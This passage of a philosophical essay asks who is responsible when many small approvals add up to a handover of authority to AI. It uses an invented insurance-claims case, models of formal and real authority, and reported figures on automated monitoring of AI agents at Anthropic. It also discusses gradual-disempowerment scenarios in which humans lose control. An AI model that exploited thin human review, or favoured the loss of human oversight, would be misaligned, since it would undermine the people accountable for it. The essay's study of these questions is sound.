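# Who Is Responsible When No One Decides the Overall Handover of Authority to AI

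## The problem of many hands and the handover of authority to AI

The problem of many hands, a concept from political ethics, is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed in different ways. The concept also applies to the handover of authority to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers, companies, regulators and users each authorize small transfers of decision-making to AI, and these may add up to a large transfer that none of them chose.

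An invented case shows how authority can pass to AI without anyone deciding on the overall handover. A software developer sells insurers an AI agent that can read a household claim, decide it, and pay or refuse it without asking anyone. At one insurer, a handler used to decide every claim and a senior colleague checked each decision. After some months with the agent, the insurer drops the second check. The insurance regulator, which requires a named person to sign every refusal, exempts claims under $1,000. Finally, the handler, who spends her days clicking "accept" on the agent's proposals, switches on a setting that accepts them automatically.

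All four have decent reasons. The developer also offers a mode in which the agent asks first, and lets customers choose. The insurer's figures show that the second check rarely changed an outcome. The regulator wants small claims settled quickly, and a refused customer can still appeal. The handler accepted the last four hundred proposals unchanged.

As a result, no person at that insurer decides an ordinary small claim, or reads one unless a customer complains. Nobody approved that outcome, because the developer was deciding about a product feature, the insurer about staff costs, the regulator about paperwork and the handler about her workload. Some of their reasons also depended on safeguards that later disappeared. The insurer could drop the second check because a handler still looked at every claim, but she stopped doing so once she found the setting. None of the four considered what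 banks, clinics and benefit offices were approving in the same months, although all these decisions together would transfer a large amount of authority to AI.

### Authority, delegation and steps

Authority here means the power to settle a question so that others act on the answer. Formal authority is the recognized right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Different parties can hold them. The handler keeps formal authority over small claims because her employer still lists her as the person who decides them, but the agent now has the real authority.

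A party with formal authority delegates when it lets someone or something else make decisions in its name while keeping the power to take them back. The handler delegates in this sense, and so, arguably, does the insurer. The developer does not, because it never had authority over anyone's claims. The regulator dropped a requirement but did not hand over any decision of its own.

Delegation is too narrow to cover the case, so this section uses the wider term *step* for one authorization by one party that lets an AI system make, or in effect settle, decisions that people used to make. A system in effect settles a decision when a person still signs but signs whatever the system proposes, which is roughly what the handler was doing before she found the setting. The *overall handover* is the total transfer of decision-making to AI that results from all the steps together.

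When a manager delegates a decision to a deputy, the deputy can answer for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a framework for tracing who is responsible for what when AI is involved, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume that an AI system cannot. They note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they think the systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. On this view, an AI system can have tasks but no duties. The assumption is standard in both law and philosophy, though it can be disputed. If it holds, a step in the handover moves a decision to the system, but any responsibility for the decision must stay with people or institutions, or lapse.

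Responsibility could also remain with many different people. Porter and colleagues call AI an "exacerbated case" of the problem of many hands, because so many actors influence how a system behaves and the consequences of that behavior.

### Thompson's problem, and two answers he rejected

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions and policies of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Philosophers who wrote about public ethics in the 1970s were preoccupied with "dirty hands", the possibility that public office may require acts that would be wrong in private life. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) complained that they portrayed the official as a solitary figure who gathered the information and carried out the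 decision alone. Real officials seldom work like that, so it is difficult "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for a political outcome.

People usually respond in one of two ways, and Thompson thought that both distort the notion of responsibility. One, the hierarchical answer, puts responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. The fullest readily available account of his 1980 objections to it is Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes whose host warns that he cannot vouch for them. According to the notes, Thompson objected that chains of authority are a poor model of politics and that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly. He was also suspicious of how readily leaders "accept full responsibility", since doing so cuts short the inquiry into who was at fault. Thompson (2014) makes this last point himself in *Responsibility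 for Failures of Government*, where he writes that a leader who takes responsibility in the familiar ritual typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for responsible people often stops there.

The collective answer holds either the organization itself or everyone in it equally responsible. This erases differences we ordinarily care about, because an official who protested against a bad plan is held no less responsible than one who pushed it through. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if we hold only organizations responsible, then either all their members are equally blameworthy or all of them are excused. He accepts fining an organization or condemning its conduct, but he objects to holding only the organization responsible, partly because individual members bear the consequences of any sanction on it and individual officials have to carry out the response.

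What Thompson proposes in their place is personal responsibility, on two criteria. A person bears moral responsibility for a result to the extent that

1. something the person did or failed to do was a cause of it (the causal criterion), and
2. the person acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion (the volitional criterion).

Thompson chose these two criteria because a wide range of moral theories share them. How they apply to a developer, an insurer, a regulator or a handler depends on what each of them could know and do.

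Thompson was fairly optimistic. He held that, if we judge excuses carefully, we can hold officials personally responsible more often than the hierarchical and collective answers suggest. He therefore saw "many hands" as a difficulty, not as proof that nobody is responsible. Later writers have used the phrase more strictly. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, whose book on the subject was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reserve it for situations in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but not any of the individuals. The insurance case clearly presents Thompson's difficulty, but deciding whether it also meets the stricter definition takes further argument, both about the four individuals and about whether they form a collective at all.

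The concept fits AI less well than government in two ways. Thompson's officials worked within one state, mostly under identifiable superiors. The developer, the insurer, the regulator and the handler have no common superior below the legislature, which is far removed from all four approvals, and they belong to no single organization that could be held responsible in their place. The two answers that Thompson found inadequate for government are therefore harder even to state for AI.

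The other strain concerns the outcome. Thompson's later examples are the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007. Each was a disaster that made people look for someone to blame and led to an official investigation. A gradual transfer of decisions may never produce such an event, so nobody may ever start asking who is responsible. It still falls within the concept, because Thompson explicitly includes patterns of decision-making, and an organization's continuing practices and structures, among the outcomes for which we can hold officials responsible.

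### The responsibility gap

Writers on AI more often use another idea, the responsibility gap. Matthias (2004) introduced it for learning machines in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias argues that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she has control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. This works well enough for ordinary machines because the operating manual, often an unwritten one, divides control between maker and user. In his example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions fall outside the ordinary understanding of how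 candles behave.

Learning machines upset the division of responsibility. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. A system that learns by trial and error while in service also has to make some mistakes to improve, so such errors are not simply defects.

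A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct every line. With a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, she can only test its behavior from outside. If the network keeps learning in use, even the tests go out of date. Matthias concludes that designers gradually hand control to the machine, and partly to the environment in which it operates. This creates what he calls a responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility.

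The term also has a broader sense, used here, in which a responsibility gap is a situation where responsibility for an outcome seems called for but, for whatever reason, no one meets the conditions for bearing it. Some authors call this a "responsibility void". Braham and van Hees, for example, use that term when several people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Their definition involves no machine, and they regard such voids as one facet of Thompson's problem.

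Matthias's gap and the possible gap in the insurance case therefore have different causes. If the agent were replaced with a fixed table of rules that pays any claim under $1,000 with a receipt and a photograph and refuses the others, anyone could read the table and predict every result. Matthias's worry would disappear, because whoever wrote the table or put it to use would control what it does. But the four approvals would still add up to an arrangement no one chose, in which no person decides small claims. Matthias's gap could also arise without many hands, for example if someone working alone built a learning robot for her own home.

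AI systems tend to raise both problems at once, so the two are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Better testing, or better methods for inspecting what a network has learned, would narrow Matthias's gap. Neither would make anyone decide how much authority to hand over in total. Both might even increase that total, since each party has a better reason to approve the next step when a system is more predictable.

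Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* elevators of that type if it failed to advertise the dangers properly. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is close to the main point for the overall handover, because the steps in the handover resemble the sale rather than the half-hour wait. Shipping the agent, dropping the check, granting the exemption and switching on the setting are ordinary human decisions, and the people who make them control them about as fully as anyone controls anything at work. The machine's unpredictability does not excuse them for taking the step, though it may excuse them for some of what the machine does afterward.

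In another footnote, Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and writes that "the society as a whole decides to employ an inherently risky technology". He does not explain how society makes this decision, and if the four approvals are at all typical, it may never make one.

### Five senses of "responsible"

So far "responsible" has covered several different things. Van de Poel and his co-authors, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, distinguish five normative senses. Three are backward-looking, which is to say that they concern what has already happened:

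- *accountability*: having to explain one's conduct to those entitled to ask;
- *blameworthiness*: being a proper target of blame for the outcome;
- *liability*: owing compensation or some other remedy for it.

Two are forward-looking:

- *obligation*: having a duty to see to it that some state of affairs comes about;
- *virtue*: taking on such duties voluntarily, and using judgment where they compete.

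A party can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. The insurer may owe money to a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused, even if no one at the insurer did anything blameworthy. The regulator may have to explain its exemption to a parliamentary committee, even if it had excellent reasons for granting it. To be accountable, a party must also answer to a body that can question its conduct, judge it and impose consequences. Thompson adds that accountability should track responsibility, meaning contribution to the outcome, because sanctions on people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible are unlikely to change what anyone does.

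The question of who is responsible for the overall handover contains four questions. The first is whether anyone decided it. If some person or body did, the case is much more ordinary than it looks and involves fewer hands. If no one did, the second question is whether we can still blame individuals for their steps, or for failing to notice where the steps were leading. The third is who must answer for the whole, and to whom, given that each party can truthfully say that it approved only a part. The fourth is whom we should put in charge of the whole from now on. Answering it does not depend on finding anyone at fault, and Thompson's later work on responsibility for the design of organizations bears on it most directly. Even if we agree that someone should watch the whole, we still have to decide who. Van de Poel and colleagues make a related point about consequentialism, the view that the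 rightness of acts depends on their results. A consequentialist can know which state of affairs to bring about and still need a further principle to settle whose job that is.

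## What the overall handover consists of and how it can be measured

A person in charge of the overall handover would learn little from the record of who has the right to decide what. In the insurance case, that record hardly changes, because the handler keeps the right to decide small claims long after she has stopped deciding any.

### How control moves while the right to decide stays put

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this kind of shift inside companies. A principal, such as a chief executive, has the formal authority to choose which project to carry out. An agent, meaning someone who works on the principal's behalf, investigates the options and proposes one. All the projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing.

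The principal also investigates, and has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth. The agent's probability is *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her own favorite, whatever the agent proposed. If only the agent knows, she accepts the agent's proposal, because that is better for her than guessing or doing nothing. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the chance that the agent is informed and the principal is not.

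Suppose a principal starts out attentive, with a mediocre agent, and later has less time and a much better agent:

| What happens | Attentive principal (*E* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5) | Busy principal (*E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows and decides | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The principal accepts without knowing | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The agent's real authority rises from one case in ten to more than seven in ten, while the principal keeps the right to decide every case.

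It can be sensible for her to let this happen. Suppose her favorite project is worth *B* to her and the agent's favorite is worth 0.9*B* to her on average. Aghion and Tirole call this fraction congruence and write it as α. Ignoring the effort she spends investigating, her expected benefit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. That is 0.89*B* while she is attentive and about 0.85*B* once she is busy, so she loses around 5 percent of the benefit and avoids most of the work. If α were 0.5, she would lose about a third of the benefit from the same change.

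The principal also has less reason to investigate for herself when the agent is better. Her gain from investigating slightly more is proportional to 1 − α*e*, because her own knowledge helps only when the agent would have found nothing, or something she likes less. With α at 0.9, this factor falls from 0.55 to 0.19 as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. So she investigates less, and the agent's real authority grows without her ever deciding to hand anything over.

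Aghion and Tirole find other conditions that give the agent more real authority. A principal with too many subordinates cannot look into each proposal, and one facing an urgent decision tends to approve after a cursory look. When several owners share the profit, each has less reason to investigate, so the agent has more real authority unless investigating gets very much harder the more one owner does. The insurer behaved rather like one of those owners when it stopped checking for itself because the handler still was.

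All of this assumes that the principal and agent want similar enough things that the agent's preferred option is better for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mostly take the degree of similarity as given. For AI systems it is one of the main things in dispute, and it may be lower in the cases nobody checks. If some proposals would do real harm, an uninformed principal shouldn't accept without evidence. In a variant of their model, she withholds approval until the agent has shown her evidence that rules out the harmful options. A person who clicks "accept" from habit in that situation still gives the system real authority, but she can no longer say that accepting was the best she could do with what she knew.

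The model's account of initiative also fits AI agents poorly. Human subordinates investigate harder when the boss interferes less, since their work is more likely to count, and Aghion and Tirole treat this extra initiative as a main benefit of giving up control. That incentive doesn't apply to the claims agent when the handler stops reading. The quality of its proposals depends mostly on what the developer built. The insurer still gains speed and saves on wages, but it doesn't get the extra initiative that makes loose supervision of people worthwhile in the model.

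Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. One of their suggestions, and the one most companies could follow with data they already have, is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. This count can mislead badly because it depends on both how often the superior is informed and how often she disagrees. In the simple version of the model, the agent's favorite is either exactly what the principal wants (with probability α) or worthless to her. She overrules the agent whenever she is informed (with probability *E*) and the two differ, so the share of proposals she overrules is *E*(1 − α). Someone who examines every proposal from a system she disagrees with one time in fifty will overrule 2 percent. So will someone who examines one proposal in ten from a system she would disagree with one time in five. The insurer's finding that its second check rarely changed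 an outcome is consistent with either case.

### Three dimensions of a handover

The model covers one decision at a time. To describe a handover across many decisions, we need at least three dimensions:

- *range*: which decisions an AI system makes or in effect settles, how many there are and how much depends on them;
- *depth of review*: how likely a person is to learn enough to decide otherwise before the decision takes effect (roughly Aghion and Tirole's *E*);
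- *cost of taking the decision back*: what people would have to spend or give up to make decisions of that kind themselves again.

The cost of reversal matters because a right to reverse a decision is worth little if nobody can afford to use it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a related case, contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without asking and the principal can stop the project afterward at a cost. She will do so only when the gain exceeds that cost. If reopening a settled claim costs the insurer $300 in staff time, it will leave a $200 mistake uncorrected even when someone notices it.

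A pocket calculator's range excludes it from the handover if we count only decisions, meaning choices that a competent person could have made differently. The user settles the answer when she enters the numbers and picks the operation. If we counted all outputs, arithmetic would be one of the largest handovers in history, because accountants rely on calculators constantly, almost nobody checks the results by hand, and going back to long division would be extremely expensive. High congruence alone would not exclude the calculator. An AI system that always chose what its user would have chosen would still have real authority, although that authority would be harmless to her.

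Depth of review has to include human review of the rule as well as of the single case. Suppose a bank's loan officers never override a credit score, so they have formal authority over loans but don't use it. If the bank's risk committee read the scoring formula, argued about it and set the cutoff, the officers' authority has passed to the committee, and people still decide, through a rule instead of one applicant at a time. If the score comes from a model that learned its weights from data, and the committee saw only that defaults went down, much less human review remains at either level. Taking the decision back can also be harder if investors and other lenders expect the bank to use the score, even though the bank is formally free to drop it.

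Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes changes to a company's software, and approves its changes without reading them. *E* is then close to zero, because the programmer has no more control than one who has switched approval off. The range is also wider than it looks, since one change can contain dozens of small choices, such as what data to store or what to do when something fails. It is harder to judge how reversible the handover is. The programmer can undo any single change in seconds, because the company keeps every earlier version. But after two years of such changes, there may be no one left who understands the software well enough to maintain it, which would make the overall handover hard to reverse.

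The effects of removing reviewers can't simply be added together either. Suppose two people independently check each claim and each catches 80 percent of the errors. Together they miss 4 percent. Each could correctly predict that if she alone stopped, the share of missed errors would rise to 20 percent, which might be tolerable for small claims. But if both stop, each relying on that prediction, every error is missed.

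Someone responsible for the overall handover would therefore be responsible for a pattern: where AI systems have real authority, how much human review is left after all the steps have interacted, and how hard it would be to go back. No single number summarizes this pattern, because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a million traffic-light timings against a thousand parole decisions. We can still compare two states when, in one of them, AI systems have authority in more areas, there is less human review, and going back would be harder.

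### What the available figures measure

The most detailed figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI and explained in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, when more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5.

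Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even if the ratings are right, the index mainly measures range. "A human supervises" could describe either the attentive principal or the busy one, and the figure would be 26 percent in both cases.

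Other figures from Anthropic measure depth of review more directly. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system checked transcripts afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If both reports describe the same flags, the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw one in a million or fewer through this channel. The staff who assign the work presumably look at some of the rest. But software reviews most of these actions before they take effect, so how much control people keep depends on who examined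 the monitor and how closely.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with closer access than other outsiders have. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This estimate doesn't measure authority, since a laboratory could double its pace with people still making every important choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on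 the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

Figures on AI-written code are more familiar and easier to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. After a widely shared post turned this into 80 percent of engineers having "moved to agents", State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) pointed out that the figure measures code, not headcount. It also doesn't measure how much decision-making engineers handed over. Code counts equally toward the percentage whether an engineer specified a feature in detail and read every line, handing over typing and some design, or asked for "something that works" and merged the result, handing over nearly everything.

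The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. People there were still reviewing code, but like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, they received more proposals than they could study. Outside the company, The Next Web attributes 4.5 percent of public commits (recorded changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure roughly indicates how far such tools have spread, but doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the changes.

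Anthropic's Economic Index reports cover its customers in general. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77 percent of business uses through its programming interface showed automation patterns, in which the user hands Claude a task instead of working through it jointly, compared with about 50 percent of uses on Claude.ai, its consumer site. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) also tries to measure how much autonomy users give Claude, by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts. This is close to the right quantity, but Claude, the system whose authority is in question, is again doing the measuring. A transcript also ends when the conversation does, so it cannot show whether anyone checked the result before acting on it.

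None of these figures measures society as a whole. Most describe one company that builds AI and is probably among its heaviest users, and the rest describe customers of its products. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes broader measures: the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised, their role in legal processes and policy formation, and an AI share of national income, counted separately from labor and capital. These are suggestions for research, and most would need records that companies and governments now have little reason to keep. The paper also lists as an open question how to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, which the three hard cases raise on a much smaller scale.

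### From reasonable steps to a lasting loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues make the most developed case that the overall handover matters even if each step was reasonable. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending the result.

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that large systems such as markets and governments are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. They defend this claim less than any other part of their argument. Many citizens would say that these systems already serve a minority. If those citizens are right, there is less to lose, and perhaps also less capacity to correct course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this in a footnote, where they deny claiming that the systems are just or satisfy people in every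 instance. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that something now keeps institutions partly responsive to people and that AI could weaken it. But how much we stand to lose depends on whether the systems are fairly aligned now.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions stay responsive partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

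*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence shrink. A strike has no force against an employer that can run without the strikers. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, which would make them Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal on the scale of a country. The closest real evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions already in place can survive the loss of one kind of dependence. A defender of the argument can reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. The paper's scenario removes those forms of dependence as well,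 and no country has tested that.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could come to need people less, mainly because of competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. The standard objection is that earlier machines also displaced workers, who moved on to other tasks and ended up richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may come to do both. This reply depends on that forecast being right. If people can still exercise some important kinds of judgment better or more cheaply than AI, institutions will continue to need them.

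Two further claims imply that the loss would be larger and harder to contain. The first is that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. The second is that problems can spread between the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among the three can run in any direction, so they may not keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people whose wages have disappeared, it gains leverage over citizens who no longer fund it.

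Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the handover and stop it, since the economy could be booming throughout, and that the institutions people would use to resist would be under the same pressure. Recent events suggest that noticing is easier than stopping. In September 2026, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the heads of several AI companies urged a slower pace of development, and President Trump dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax". One political moment in one country doesn't show that coordination will fail, only that public warnings from well-placed people are not enough to produce it.

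A more serious objection is that if each person had an AI assistant that faithfully served her interests, it would presumably warn her when she was about to give away too much authority. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their proposed remedies, but they deny that faithful systems would be enough, because people could still gradually lose control overall even if every system followed its instructions. The insurance case partly supports them. A perfectly loyal adviser might correctly tell the insurer that dropping the second check would give up little control and save real money, and that its competitors had already dropped it. An agreement among insurers to keep the check would help. I think the crux is whether loyal AI advisers would make such agreements much easier to reach, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't settle that question.

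Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the systems drift together, people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival, and that this loss will be irreversible. The claim of irreversibility is the weakest part of their argument. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for further research, so they have described how a point of no return could arise without showing that there is one. Their best support for it is a process they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and employers stop paying for the training. An insurer that wanted its human handlers back after ten years might find nobody who knew how to assess a claim. Its own decision to drop a check would have contributed very little to that shortage, which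 would have come mostly from other insurers and from students who had sensibly chosen to study something else.

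## Whether anyone decides the whole

Nobody in that example chose for insurers to run out of people who can assess a claim. It is less clear that nobody chooses the overall handover, because a handful of companies and governments have far more influence over it than any insurer or student. Whether that influence amounts to deciding the handover depends on what deciding it as a whole would involve.

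### Three conditions

A person or body decides the whole if three conditions hold:

- *representation*: the total appears as an option that someone can take or leave, and not only as a forecast;
- *power*: the person or body can accept or refuse that option, and the answer settles the matter;
- *attention*: the person or body makes the choice with the total in view.

Suppose an insurer's directors receive a one-page proposal under which, within three years, no employee will read an ordinary small claim unless a customer complains. If they discuss it and vote, they decide the whole handover for that insurer. The proposal doesn't need to include every detail, since a parliament can decide that a country will have nuclear power without listing the reactors. It is still the directors' decision if they dislike the result, because people often make choices they regret having to make.

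Attention is a separate condition because a board can approve something it hasn't considered. If the same proposal is on page 140 of a budget that the directors pass for other reasons, they have the option and the power to decide on the proposal, but they decide only on the budget. We may well blame them for not reading the proposal.

Someone can foresee the total, risk it or fail to stop it without deciding it. An analyst at the insurer may foresee exactly where the changes lead, but she decides nothing if nobody asks her. The developer may think there is a one-in-three chance that customers will stop checking claims, and ship the agent anyway. It then risks the total, but it decides only to release a product. A legislature that could require human review of claims but never considers doing so fails to stop the total. If it debates such a requirement, understands what will probably happen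 without one, and votes it down, then it has decided the total, even though nothing visible changes the next day.

By this standard, nobody decided that American suburbs would depend on cars, and much the same is true of most large social changes. So the absence of a decision doesn't prove that something went wrong, but it does mean that we can't find out who is responsible by looking for whoever approved the change.

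### One person and a thousand small decisions

Even one person with complete control can reach a result he never chose, as the philosopher Warren Quinn showed with an imaginary medical device in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). So the lack of an overall decision need not be due to the number of people involved.

A device passes electric current through a man's body and has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or advance by one setting. Every advance earns him $10,000, but he may never go back to a lower setting. The increments are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may also try out any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was.

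Each week, going up one more setting looks like a good deal, because he will feel no worse and have another $10,000. But White (2017) points out that at setting 1,000 he would be in enough pain to give back the $10,000,000 to turn the device off. His preferences are therefore circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

If his pain can be measured in dollars, some invented figures show where he goes wrong. Suppose the pain at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 20*n*² dollars. His best outcome is at 250, where he has earned $2.5 million and his pain is equivalent to losing $1.25 million. At 500 the two amounts are equal, at $5 million each. At 1,000 he has earned $10 million, but his pain is equivalent to losing $20 million. Each advance past 250 adds pain that is worse for him than losing the $10,000 he earns for it, but he can't detect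 this by comparing one setting with the next.

The general form of this solution is that if a thousand steps together do more harm than the money is worth, at least one step must do more harm than its payment is worth, whether or not the man can feel it, so he is mistaken to prefer every advance. But the harm is pain, and if two settings feel exactly alike, it is hard to say in what sense the higher one hurts more. Quinn accepted the man's preferences and rejected the usual theory of rational choice, under which it is irrational to pass up something one prefers, all things considered. He thought the man should pick an acceptable stopping point and keep to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there.

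The self-torturer has plenty of attention and power. He can test setting 1,000 in the first week and find it unbearable, and nobody else can touch the dial. But he lacks representation, because none of his weekly choices is between 0 and 1,000. He foresees the total and can refuse each step towards it, yet he may still reach it without having decided to. A stopping point, such as "250 settings and then no more", fixes this by giving him an option that the weekly choices don't include.

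An insurer with a single owner could be in the same position. Suppose the owner hands the agent one more type of claim each week, beginning with broken windows. No single week's change makes a noticeable difference to how well she understands her business, but three years later she may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. Unlike the self-torturer, she can take back a step, although this gets harder the longer she waits. On the other hand, he can find out what the top setting is like before he commits himself, whereas a country can't try running its benefit offices without human judgment for an afternoon and then return to where it was.

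Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like this man "in one way or another".

### Kahn's railway

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a trap of this kind involving many people, which he called the "tyranny of small decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, is the passenger train service to Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The service didn't earn enough to keep going, and the railway ended it in May 1959, to the travelers' dismay.

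Both sides can behave sensibly and still end up here. Suppose the line loses $80,000 a year, and 5,000 people would each pay $20 a year to know that there will be a train in a blizzard. The service is worth $100,000 a year to them, more than the loss. But the railway can charge them only for riding, not for keeping the line open, and on any clear day each of them has a good reason to take the car.

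*The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Living Economics' teaching summary of Kahn's article, says that markets offer consumers only small decisions and that only a government can put a big one to voters. Governments often don't do so, because they lack foresight or special interests influence them.

The railway did decide to close the line, though. It could have chosen to keep the line open, and it knew what it was choosing. But nobody decided whether a year-round connection was worth what it would cost the travelers, which was the question that mattered to them. So when a large company or a government makes a deliberate choice about AI, it is worth checking which question that choice has settled.

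### Parties and steps

Quinn's case has one party and Kahn's has thousands. Either can be combined with one step or with many:

| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| One party | An owner replaces all her claims handlers with an agent at once | The self-torturer; an owner who automates one type of claim a week |
| Many parties | Directors vote on a plan to automate all claims, or fifty insurers each automate everything in the same week | The insurance case; the travelers to Ithaca |

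When a change is divided into many steps, no choice presents the total change, because each one compares only the next state with the present one. People usually stop paying attention to the total too, because they rarely keep in mind something no one has asked them about.

Dividing a change among many parties takes away their power to decide the whole only if they have no common procedure for deciding. Directors can vote, so they can decide the whole as well as a single owner can. The remaining question is how to divide responsibility for the vote among them, which is Thompson's original problem of many hands. Fifty insurers acting separately have no common procedure, so each can refuse the change for itself but not for the industry.

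The two difficulties therefore need different remedies. A government ministry with authority over every insurer would solve the problem of many parties, but it could still drift toward giving AI full authority by granting one exemption at a time. Fixed limits address the problem of many steps, but fifty insurers could each keep to their own limit and still collectively eliminate the profession. If each kept just enough handlers for its difficult claims, there might be too few trainees for any college to teach.

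The overall handover involves many parties and many steps, so it has both problems, unless a few parties are powerful enough to count as deciding for everyone.

### The case that a few actors do decide

Very few companies work at the frontier of AI development, building the most capable models. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him promising to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

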